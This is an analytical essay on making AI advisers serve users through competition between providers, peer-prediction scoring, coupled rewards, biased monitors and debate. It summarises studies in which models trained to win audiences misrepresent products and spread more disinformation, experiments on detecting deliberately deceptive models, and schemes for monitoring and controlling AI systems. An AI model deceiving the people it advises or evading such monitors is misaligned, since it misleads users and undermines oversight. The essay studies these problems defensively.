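One of these requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user her best action, given everything either of them knows. When this holds, she again gets within 2ε of V* in every equilibrium. The proof is nearly the same. Once she learns the best action, she takes it, so it makes no difference which adviser told her.

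The other result allows for an aligned adviser that could teach her only roughly how good each action is, but it assumes that she reports her current estimates honestly in every round of the conversation. She must also choose her action partly at random, with better actions more likely (economists call this quantal response). Her knowledge and the advisers' knowledge must overlap, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other.

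The formula for this guarantee includes a loss from her random choices and a loss from imperfect agreement. Reducing either one increases the other unless the conversation gets longer. With ten possible actions, the two losses add up to more than 1, the whole range of utility, until the conversation reaches nearly 4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. The formula therefore gives no meaningful guarantee for any conversation a person could have, although real conversations may reach agreement far sooner than this worst case.

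Biases that cancel out are not enough if the advisers ignore each other, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. A judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Her utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same utility as the judge if she convicts and 0 if she acquits. The defence lawyer gets the same utility as the judge if she acquits and 0 if she convicts. The lawyers' utilities therefore add up to the judge's, and the weighted alignment condition holds once all the utilities are on a common scale.

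Both lawyers know the truth, but each plans as if the judge would listen to nobody else. The prosecutor tells her nothing, since she would convict on her initial belief anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and in this example she acquits in that case. She therefore convicts half of the guilty defendants and acquits everyone else, for an average utility of 5/3. She would get the same utility by ignoring both lawyers and convicting everybody, and would get 2 if she knew the truth.

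A prosecutor who knew what the defence lawyer was doing would tell the judge which defendants were guilty. The prosecutor's average utility would double, from 2/3 to 4/3, and the judge would get her 2. So putting the same question to four chatbots and pooling the answers meets only part of the theorem's conditions. The chatbots' developers also have to respond to what their rivals offer.

Collina and colleagues simulated that kind of response with a few small tables of utilities. Most of the tables were artificial, but one used film ratings, with fans of different genres as the providers. Each provider began with the rule that would be best for it without rivals. Providers the user had not chosen then took turns looking for a rule that was better for both themselves and the user, until none could find one. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

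In the simulations, the user always got at least what the theorem guarantees, even in the worst equilibrium. She usually got more, but in a few cases she got exactly the guaranteed amount, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Going from one provider to two brought a large gain in most cases. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the weighted alignment condition fails. The simulations had at most six providers and no language models acting strategically, so they test the mathematics more than they provide evidence about markets.

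### How many advisers it takes

The drug companies' biases cancel because each company favours its own products. Collina and colleagues describe another way to meet the condition, in which many developers try to match the user's utility and err in random directions. In that case the AI systems, not the developers, are the strategic players, because a developer that keeps making such errors could not switch to the ideal rule on demand.

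Suppose that for each action and state, every adviser's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1 whose average is the user's utility. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the mean of k such numbers misses the user's utility by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). If there are |A| actions and |Y| states, the chance of a miss anywhere is at most |A||Y| times that. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

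k > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / (2ε²).

With 10 actions, 10 states and δ = 0.05, this comes to 415 independent models for ε = 0.1 and 1,659 for ε = 0.05. Even with 415 models, the user could lose 2ε, or a fifth of the range. The number of states matters much less than the precision. With a million states instead of ten, the number of models for ε = 0.1 rises only from 415 to 991.

Collina and colleagues name six providers as examples: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, AWS and xAI. With six models, the formula gives an ε of 0.83, which guarantees nothing. But the formula is a sufficient condition that assumes equal weights, so a market might need far fewer models than the formula requires if unequal weights fit better.

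The experiments tested this by using variants of a prompt to simulate slightly misaligned advisers. For moral judgements, the language model GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset when prompted to judge them as an ordinary person with common sense would. These scores stood in for the user's utility. The model then scored the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of the prompt, each representing one adviser. For films, average human ratings from MovieLens stood in for the user's utility, and the model supplied the advisers' ratings under 100 prompts to rate films as an average viewer would.

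On ETHICS, combining all 100 variants with the best non-negative weights gave a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single variant. On MovieLens it was 75 per cent lower, or 71 per cent if the weights had to add up to 1. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by about 30 per cent on ETHICS and by about half on MovieLens. The best fits used only 18 to 26 variants on average. Results were similar when the variants came from six quite different personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst.

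Plain averaging did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single variant. If the variants' errors had been independent and in all directions, they would mostly have cancelled in a plain average of 100. The poor result suggests that the variants shared a bias, which is unsurprising for 100 prompts to one model. The experiment also measured average error, while ε is the largest error for any action and state, so the fit could be good overall but poor in a few cases.

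In a somewhat more realistic test, Collina and colleagues compared individual Americans' answers in Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine language models. A weighted combination of the models consistently matched a person better than the best single model did. The central idea, that a mixture of models can be closer to a person than any one of them, therefore holds up reasonably well. It is still unknown how close a mixture gets on questions where a provider has money at stake.

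### Models that make the same mistakes

The sample-size bound depends heavily on the errors being independent. If k errors are equally large on average and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them helps only as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent errors would.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation (ρ) of about 0.68 between agents running the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 415 agents to fewer than 1.5. A market of ten honest agents was right on 67.6 per cent of questions, about the same as one agent working alone (70.2 per cent).

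Models from different developers must differ in their errors to some extent, but several studies have found a good deal of overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions, 71 on another and 20 on a third. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and the overlap was larger among more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The link with accuracy is worrying for the market argument because users will mostly choose among the more accurate models.

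*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlation between each pair of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

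*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers from four models about the world's writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they shared biases, overestimating and underestimating the same features. Averaging their answers would therefore leave the error in place.

All of these studies measured mistakes about facts, while the weighted alignment condition is about what providers want. If every adviser believes the same falsehood, an aligned adviser with the same knowledge would believe it too, so V* falls and the theorem still holds. The studies are evidence against the condition only if the causes of the shared mistakes also produce shared biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback cause the correlation, and both could plausibly shape a model's values as well as its beliefs.

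Competing advisers can share commercial interests in the same way. Rival drug companies disagree about which drug doctors should prescribe, but they may all prefer that doctors prescribe a drug rather than exercise. Chatbot providers may all gain when people use chatbots more, so there might be no provider that gains by telling a user when she should stop asking an AI and see a person.

### Many users and personalised advisers

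The doctor in the theorem is a single user, but real providers serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to this case and finds that the result depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

This version of the condition has two parts. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of terms, one for each user's action. Each user's utility must be roughly a weighted sum of the providers' terms for that user, with no negative weights. This fits a drug company that wants as many doctors as possible to prescribe its drug and cares more about some doctors than others. Only some of the providers need to meet the condition, and adding providers that don't meet it can't invalidate the guarantee.

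If each provider can offer each user her own adviser, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser that knew what those providers all know. The proof repeats the earlier argument one user at a time, which works because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what anyone else sees.

If each provider has to offer everyone the same adviser, the guarantee can disappear. In an example from the paper, two providers both know which of many options is correct, and two users know nothing. A user gains a lot by choosing the correct option and a little by doing nothing. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. Since the users are alike, an adviser that informs one informs both. Each provider gets 2/3 if both stay silent, but would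 get only 1/3 by revealing the answer, so silence is an equilibrium in which both users do nothing.

With personalised advisers, provider 1 can inform user 1 alone and raise its own utility from 2/3 to 1. Provider 2 can do the same with user 2. Once both have done so, both users know the answer and each provider's utility falls to 1/3. Both providers would have been better off if they had agreed to stay silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete their prices down to cost.

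New users can also make existing users worse off when everyone depends on one adviser. In one of the paper's examples, a provider willingly informs its only user until a second user arrives, and the provider wants this user to take no action. The provider then stops informing anyone, and the original user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised advisers, the original users keep their guarantee.

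An adviser that is the same for everyone can still work under the stricter condition that each provider's utility is roughly a non-negative weighted sum of its users' utilities. If the provider can also reveal everything it knows, it gains by doing so. Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against survey data, with political groups as users and language models as providers, though the models were not competing for users. The looser condition fitted fairly well, and better with more models, though some groups were harder to match. Errors were about 40 per cent larger under the stricter condition.

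Account-based chatbots that remember their users are close to the personalised case, and open-weight models are close to the non-personalised one. The theory therefore favours the kind of product that collects the most information about its users. This is a reason for caution because, as the paper points out, a single provider that can tailor messages to each person can exploit each of them separately. Personalisation benefits users only when providers compete. If a chatbot's memory of a user makes it hard for her to switch, she has personalisation without much competition.

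### Users who misjudge their advisers

All of these results assume that the user knows how well she would do with each adviser, but small errors matter little. Suppose her estimate for each adviser is off by at most η. If she were getting less than V* − 2η, an honest adviser would still look better to her than any other, so she would choose a provider that switched to honest advice. The earlier proof then applies, and she gets at least V* − max(2ε, 2η).

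But providers partly control η. A provider can win users by giving better advice or by making its advice look better than it is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train language models purely to win an audience. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news on social media.

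For the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real products. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, each of whom commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The model was instructed throughout to stay truthful.

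The training worked, though the gains were small. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of contests against those of the original model. El and Zou then asked GPT-4o to flag bad behaviour in what the models wrote about new products, candidates and news stories:

| Percentage of messages flagged, before and after training with text feedback | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
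| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten figures went up. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent on social media. Many of the other changes are small in absolute terms. For Llama, the rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches in a thousand.

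The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described only by age, income and similar facts. On average, populism rose again by 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, while election disinformation did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So there is some evidence that competition for an audience increases deception, but it is inconsistent and comes from small models.

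When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales pitches, the participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the rate that tests with simulated people had predicted.

*Moloch's Bargain* doesn't contradict the theorem, because its audience could not do what the theorem requires of the user. Customers saw two pitches and could not inspect the product. In one case the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A customer who bought the case and found it was hard plastic might not trust that seller again, but nobody in the experiment received a product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

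How well competition protects a user depends on whether, and how soon, she can learn which adviser was right. A doctor who sees within a week whether her patients recover can compare advisers fairly well. Someone who wants advice on a pension or an election may not find out for decades, if ever, and until then she can judge advisers only by how convincing they sound.

The experiment also left out rivals with opposing interests. The same model wrote both pitches, and neither pitch could include a response to the other. A competing seller with access to the product description could have told customers that the description did not mention silicone, but the training did not reward this.

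## Rewards that depend on what other agents say and do

A designer can make an agent's reward depend on what other agents report or do, for example by rewarding it for exposing another agent's false claim. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how much a designer can achieve this way without knowing what the agents want or can do. Their paper, which they call preliminary, contains theory but no experiments.

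The agents in this theory act as well as talk. They may run code, place trades or manage somebody's inbox, so the designer needs them to follow instructions as well as report honestly. Each agent has a type, which consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, and its beliefs about the world and the other agents, including what they believe about it. The interaction has four steps:

1. Each agent reports a type, truthfully or not.
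2. The designer privately recommends a plan to each agent, covering whatever the agent might go on to learn.
3. Each agent learns something more about the world and then acts.
4. Each agent receives a reward that can depend on all the reports, all the actions and the true state of the world.

An agent could lie in step 1 to get a different recommendation and then ignore it in step 3. The rules are incentive compatible only if no such combination increases the agent's reward. Some lies are impossible, because an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one beyond its abilities.

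A designer loses nothing by asking agents for their types, a result economists call the revelation principle. Suppose another scheme has an equilibrium in which each type of agent behaves in a certain way. The designer could instead ask each agent for its type and recommend what that type would have done under the other scheme. If an agent could gain by claiming to be another type, it could also have gained under the original scheme by imitating that type, so that behavior would not have been an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the principle for agents with hidden abilities, and then look for rewards that make honesty and obedience worthwhile.

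### Scoring reports against each other

Peer scoring rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts other agents' reports. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate it with two agents and a state of the world that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the state is 1, both agents are type H. If the state is 0, one agent is type H and the other is type L, and each is equally likely to be the L. An L therefore knows that the other agent is an H. An H believes that the other agent is an H with probability 2/3 and an L with probability 1/3.

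The human wants both agents to take action 1 when the state is 1 and action 0 when it is 0. The agents' true types determine the state, which is 1 if both are H-types and 0 otherwise. But each agent gets a utility of 1 from taking action 1 in either state. An L-type would like the designer to believe it is an H-type, because the designer would then recommend the action it prefers.

To prevent this, the designer looks up the beliefs that belong to the reported type and scores them against the other agent's report. The quadratic score is twice the probability that those beliefs gave to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. If an agent reports H and so does the other, the score is 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 7/9. The four possible scores are:

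| The agent reports | The other agent reports H | The other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, either type loses 2/9 by lying. An H-type that tells the truth expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9, while one that claims to be an L expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. An L-type knows that the other agent will report H, so it gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying.

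The quadratic score penalises lies in general. An agent with beliefs p that reports a type with beliefs q expects to lose the squared distance between p and q. In the example, the two types' probabilities differ by 1/3 for each possible report, so an agent that lies expects to lose (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9.

The score gives each agent a reason to report honestly, while the rest of the reward makes it take the recommended action. The designer subtracts whatever utility the agent would get from that action and imposes an unlimited penalty for any other. An obedient agent's total payoff is then just its score, so both agents report honestly and the human always gets the actions she wants.

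In more complicated cases, an agent can gain by lying about its preferences, because the designer subtracts the utility of the type that the agent *claims* to be. The designer then has to multiply the score by enough to outweigh that gain. If the agent could gain at most 1 from a lie that lowers its score by 2/9, multiplying by 4.5 is enough. If the two types' beliefs differ by only 0.01 for each possible report, the lie lowers the score by 0.0002, and the multiplier has to be 5,000.

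Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with a large enough multiplier, the designer can get the agents to carry out any plan they are capable of, however badly misaligned they are. This is the purest form of the strong claim about incentives, and it requires unlimited rewards and penalties. Those are easier to arrange for AI systems than for people, since a larger number in a training run need not cost money, but an operator who uses processor time or permissions as rewards will run out of both.

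Different types must also hold different beliefs about the other agents. A heating adviser with a strong bias towards boilers may have the same beliefs about its rival as one with a weak bias, and the designer then can't use the score to tell them apart. She also has to know which beliefs go with each type, even though she needed the scheme because she knew so little about the agents. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and suggest looking for schemes that depend less on the fine details of beliefs.

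Honesty is an equilibrium in the example, but there are others. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, neither gains by changing its report. The first gets 1 instead of 7/9, and the second gets 1/9 instead of −1. The reports contain no information, and both agents always take action 0, which is wrong half the time.

### Peer scoring with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a form of peer scoring on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The designer of the scoring method doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs, because a separate language model estimates how well one answer predicts another.

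Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in their conference slides by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because going around the curve adds a turn, but the obvious answer is 3. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to guess that anybody will say 4. So a person who can't solve the puzzle can still find out who knows more by seeing who can predict the other's answer.

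A designer could ask agents for their predictions and reward those who predict others well and are hard to predict themselves. But an agent could exploit this by predicting honestly and answering the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask agents only for their answers, and a separate model, which they call the expert, makes the predictions. For each pair of agents, the expert estimates the probability of the second agent's answer before and after reading the first agent's answer. The first agent's score is

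log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

If reading the first answer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.05, the score is about −0.69. Every agent takes both roles with every other agent. Most answers were 300 to 1,000 words long, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final line.

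Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score. At equilibrium, an agent's average score is the amount of information its answer carries about the others' answers. Distorting an answer can't add information, but it doesn't always remove any. If all the agents swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, the agents would score as well as if they had been honest.

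Models trained on different data won't start from the same beliefs. A second theorem covers this case if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same varied population. Suppose there are four possible answers, any two agents' probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), and one agent's answer can change the probability of another's by at most the same factor. The theorem then requires 1,474 participants and as many experts for honesty to be within 0.1 of the best strategy with 95 per cent probability. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used a handful of models, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

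The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and hid the correct answers from the scoring process. They first made a model deceptive by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score.

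The repair restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert was far too weak to answer most of the questions itself. It also worked better than the usual alternative of having a language model read and grade each answer, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also found that a weak expert can be *better* than a strong one at detecting deception. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can largely work out the answer alone, so a witness's testimony makes little difference to the juror's predictions. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. In another test, they correlated each method's scores with whether the answers were correct:

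| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because each compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. But with the largest expert, correct answers tended to get *lower* peer scores, so a designer who chose the wrong expert could train a model to give wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the designer still has to assume that the best expert on those questions is also the best on questions nobody can answer.

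The size gap explains only part of the results. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher 78.5 per cent of the time if the copies were of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 54.1 per cent of the time if they were of the expert itself. That fits the juror story. However, Qwen2.5-3B favoured the honest copy of the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 44.3 per cent of the time, which is below chance, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured the honest copy of itself 74.1 per cent of the time.

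How well peer scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Average peer scores correlated with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75), but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer scoring seems to work where answers rest on a chain of reasoning, so that one answer can reveal something about the reasoning behind another. Much of the advice people want from AI does not rest on reasoning of this kind.

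Three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest, so the score might have rewarded agreement with the majority rather than honesty. Qiu and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and with models from different families, and weak experts still did well. They also got similar results with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. But when at least half of four participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral-7B, the deceptive answers scored higher, even though the deceptive participants had not agreed to cooperate. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher.

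None of these models chose its answers to raise its score. The deceptive participants followed a prompt or their earlier training, and the researchers generated and ranked the training pairs beforehand. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that peer scores can identify honest answers and help train a model towards them. They don't test whether a capable agent that understood the scoring would find honesty to be its best strategy, which is what the theorems are about.

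*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) uses the same signal to decide which sources an AI summary should rely on. The system splits a draft summary into separate claims, finds each source's position on every claim, and scores the sources by how informatively they agree. It then drops the unreliable sources and rewrites the summary. Here the incentive acts on whoever writes the sources, since a publisher that wants readers has a reason to be accurate.

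Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and treated the last answer as the group's. They measured how much each earlier answer raised the probability of the last one. After training without an answer key, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. But each model's training gave less weight to its own informative answers, on the theory that a model that already agrees with the group has less to change. The method pools knowledge among cooperative models but gives no agent a reason to be honest.

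### Coupled rewards

A designer can also make one agent's reward depend on another agent's action, without asking either for a report. Suppose two agents each control the heating in half of a house. Both know the temperature θ that the homeowner wants, but the designer doesn't. Agent 1 prefers θ + b₁ and agent 2 prefers θ + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are their biases. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the temperature it chooses and the one it prefers. The homeowner's loss is the sum of the squared differences between each chosen temperature and θ.

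In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the designer doesn't know either agent's bias, b₁ or b₂, but does know the function f for which b₂ = f(b₁). This function is continuous and always decreasing, with f(0) = 0, so the biases have opposite signs unless both are 0. For example, if f(b) = −b/4, the biases could be 0.4 and −0.1. Left alone, the agents would then choose θ + 0.4 and θ − 0.1, and the homeowner would lose 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17.

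Somebody who doesn't know θ can still work out both biases from the gap between the two temperatures. On this curve, b₂ − b₁ is always −1.25 times b₁. Agent 2's temperature is 0.5 lower than agent 1's, so b₁ must be 0.4 and b₂ −0.1.

But the homeowner doesn't want a gap of 0.5, since any gap means that at least one half of the house is at the wrong temperature. The designer therefore chooses rewards that shrink the gap to a known fraction η of its size. If η is 0.2, a gap of 0.1 between the agents' actions means their biases differ by 0.5. The general formula for the rewards uses integrals, but for this curve and this η it simplifies to a penalty of 3.5D² for agent 1 and 0.5D² for agent 2, where D is the gap.

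The agents now choose θ + 0.05 and θ − 0.05. Agent 1 is 0.35 below its preferred temperature, so raising its temperature slightly would gain it 0.7 per unit. But the larger gap would increase its fine by 2 × 3.5 × 0.1, which is also 0.7 per unit. For agent 2, the gain and the increase in the fine are both 0.1 per unit. Neither has a reason to move, and Bergemann and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique. The homeowner's loss is 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, compared with 0.17 before. In general, the loss is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2, so with an η of 0.02 it falls to 0.00005.

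The unequal fines work because agent 1, whose bias is always four times as large as agent 2's, has to move further from its preferred temperature. If both agents paid the same very large fine, they would meet halfway between their preferred temperatures, at θ + 0.15, and the homeowner would lose 0.045. The designer can work out the right fines from the curve alone, and the same fines work for every pair of biases on it.

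This is closely related to the weighted alignment condition. If the two agents had these biases about a single shared temperature, weighting their utilities by 1/5 and 4/5 would cancel the biases exactly. No user chooses between the agents here, so the designer has to know the weights and build them into the rewards, unlike in Collina and colleagues' theorem.

The result no longer holds when the pair of biases can lie anywhere in the plane. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.2, for example, their difference is again −0.5, but the pair is not on the curve. Under the same fines, the agents choose θ − 0.05 and θ − 0.15, for a loss of 0.025. This is much less than the 0.13 the homeowner would lose without fines, but lowering η can never bring the loss below 0.02. If both agents have a bias of 0.4, they choose the same temperature, pay no fine, and leave the homeowner with the full loss of 0.32. Bergemann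 and colleagues say that how best to couple rewards in such cases is an open problem.

It is hard to see how a designer would learn the curve. She might train two models with opposed rewards, but she would still have to measure how their biases were related, and the scheme was meant to avoid measuring biases. The agents also need to know the curve, because each has to infer the other's bias to find the equilibrium.

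Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, an essay by an economist who designs electricity markets, points out that the designer has to build this coupling by hand and that her beliefs never change. The essay proposes prices as an alternative. In a year-long trial on the Olympic Peninsula, devices in more than a hundred households bid for electricity every few minutes, and the price rose whenever demand exceeded the local line's capacity. Households on this contract cut their peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent, and nobody had to know their preferences in advance. Prices couple agents' rewards automatically and keep adjusting, but the trial relied on metered electricity and a known limit on the line, and there is no comparable meter for how far an AI system's action is from what its user wants.

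### A monitor with its own bias

An operator may trust a weak AI system more than a strong one and use the weak one as a monitor. In Bergemann and colleagues' last example, the strong system, called the actor, will observe a state θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human wants the actor's action to equal θ, but the actor prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The monitor can't observe θ or do the task, but it can observe b, perhaps by reading the reasoning the actor writes out before acting. The monitor has its own bias, w, so it wants the action to be θ + w. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the actor's action and the action that party wants.

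The human can give the monitor three levels of authority:

- With approval, the monitor either lets the actor do as it likes or imposes a default action of 1/2.
- With permission sets, the monitor decides which actions the actor may choose from.
- With reward-setting, the monitor attaches any rewards it likes to the actor's possible actions.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is 0.3. Under approval, the monitor lets the actor go ahead, and the human loses 0.3², or 0.09. She would have lost only 0.083 under the default action. The monitor approves anyway because it shares part of the bias, so the actor's choice is only 0.2 higher than the monitor would prefer.

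With permission sets, the monitor forbids actions above 0.9. This stops the actor from overshooting when θ is high, and the human's loss falls to 0.063. With reward-setting, the monitor fines the actor 0.4 per unit of action. The fine moves the actor's favourite action from θ + 0.3 to θ + 0.1, which is also the monitor's favourite, and the human's loss is 0.01.

Now suppose the actor has no bias. Under approval, the monitor lets it act, and the human loses nothing. Under permission sets, the monitor forbids actions below 0.2, even though the actor would have chosen correctly. Under reward-setting, the monitor rewards the actor 0.2 per unit for aiming too high.

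| The human's loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1 | Actor's bias 0.3 | Actor's bias 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.09 | 0 |
| Permission sets | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Reward-setting | 0.01 | 0.01 |

More authority always helps the monitor, but it helps the human only if the actor is likely enough to be worse than the monitor. If these are the only two possible actors, the best arrangement for the human is approval when the chance of a biased actor is below about 9 per cent, permission sets between 9 and 12 per cent, and reward-setting above that. A more biased monitor should get less authority.

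The human can do better by letting the monitor choose only from a menu of reward schedules, each designed for one possible bias of the actor. The schedule for a bias of 0.3 fines the actor 0.6 per unit for actions between 0 and 1. This cancels the bias, so the action that maximizes the actor's payoff is θ. By picking a schedule, the monitor in effect reports the actor's bias.

If the schedules permitted only actions from 0 to 1, the monitor would lie by picking the schedule for a bias of 0.2, so that the actor kept a bias of 0.1 and chose the monitor's favourite action. To prevent this, every schedule also permits two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and forbids all others outside that range. The rewards for the extremes are set so that the actor takes 1.8 only if its remaining bias makes it prefer an action above 1. After an honest report, the actor never prefers such an action, apart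 from a tie when θ is exactly 1.

If the monitor reports 0.2 instead of 0.3, the actor wants θ + 0.1. When θ is above 0.9, that is more than 1, and the actor chooses 1.8 instead. The monitor gets its favourite action in the other 90 per cent of cases, but its average loss is about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it reports truthfully. The action −0.8 deters overstating the actor's bias in the same way. So the monitor reports truthfully, and the actor chooses θ.

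To write this menu, the human needs only an upper limit, w̄, on the size of the monitor's bias in either direction. The high extreme action must be greater than 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄), so a less trustworthy monitor requires more extreme actions. This threshold is about 1.56 when w̄ is 0.1 and about 2.62 when w̄ is 0.5.

The human is more likely to know what the menu requires than what peer scoring or coupled rewards require, because a limit on a bias is easier to establish than a whole set of beliefs or an exact curve. But the menu depends on the monitor reading the actor's bias almost perfectly. If an honest monitor misreads the bias by 0.02, the actor takes an extreme action in 2 per cent of cases and the human loses about 0.0135 on average, compared with about 0.0104 if she had let the monitor set rewards freely with the same error. The scheme also keeps the monitor honest by offering the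 actor a reward for doing something drastic. That may be harmless in a simulation during training, but few operators would want to offer such a reward to an agent that controls a real heating system, let alone a power grid.

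## Debate between opposing systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and the judge picks the winner. A judge who can't check all of a system's work may still be able to check one step, and debate is a method for finding the step that matters. The contest is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors as long as the two don't cooperate against the judge.

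*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then rewards whichever debater said the most true and useful things. Both may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say experiments have to establish for each setting.

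### A debate about prime numbers

For example, suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 26 primes from 1 to 100. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't want to check a hundred. The other debater, the challenger, knows there are only 25 and asks the claimant to divide its total between the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, so the challenger picks that half and asks the claimant to divide its count in the same way.

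| Range in dispute | Primes according to the claimant | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

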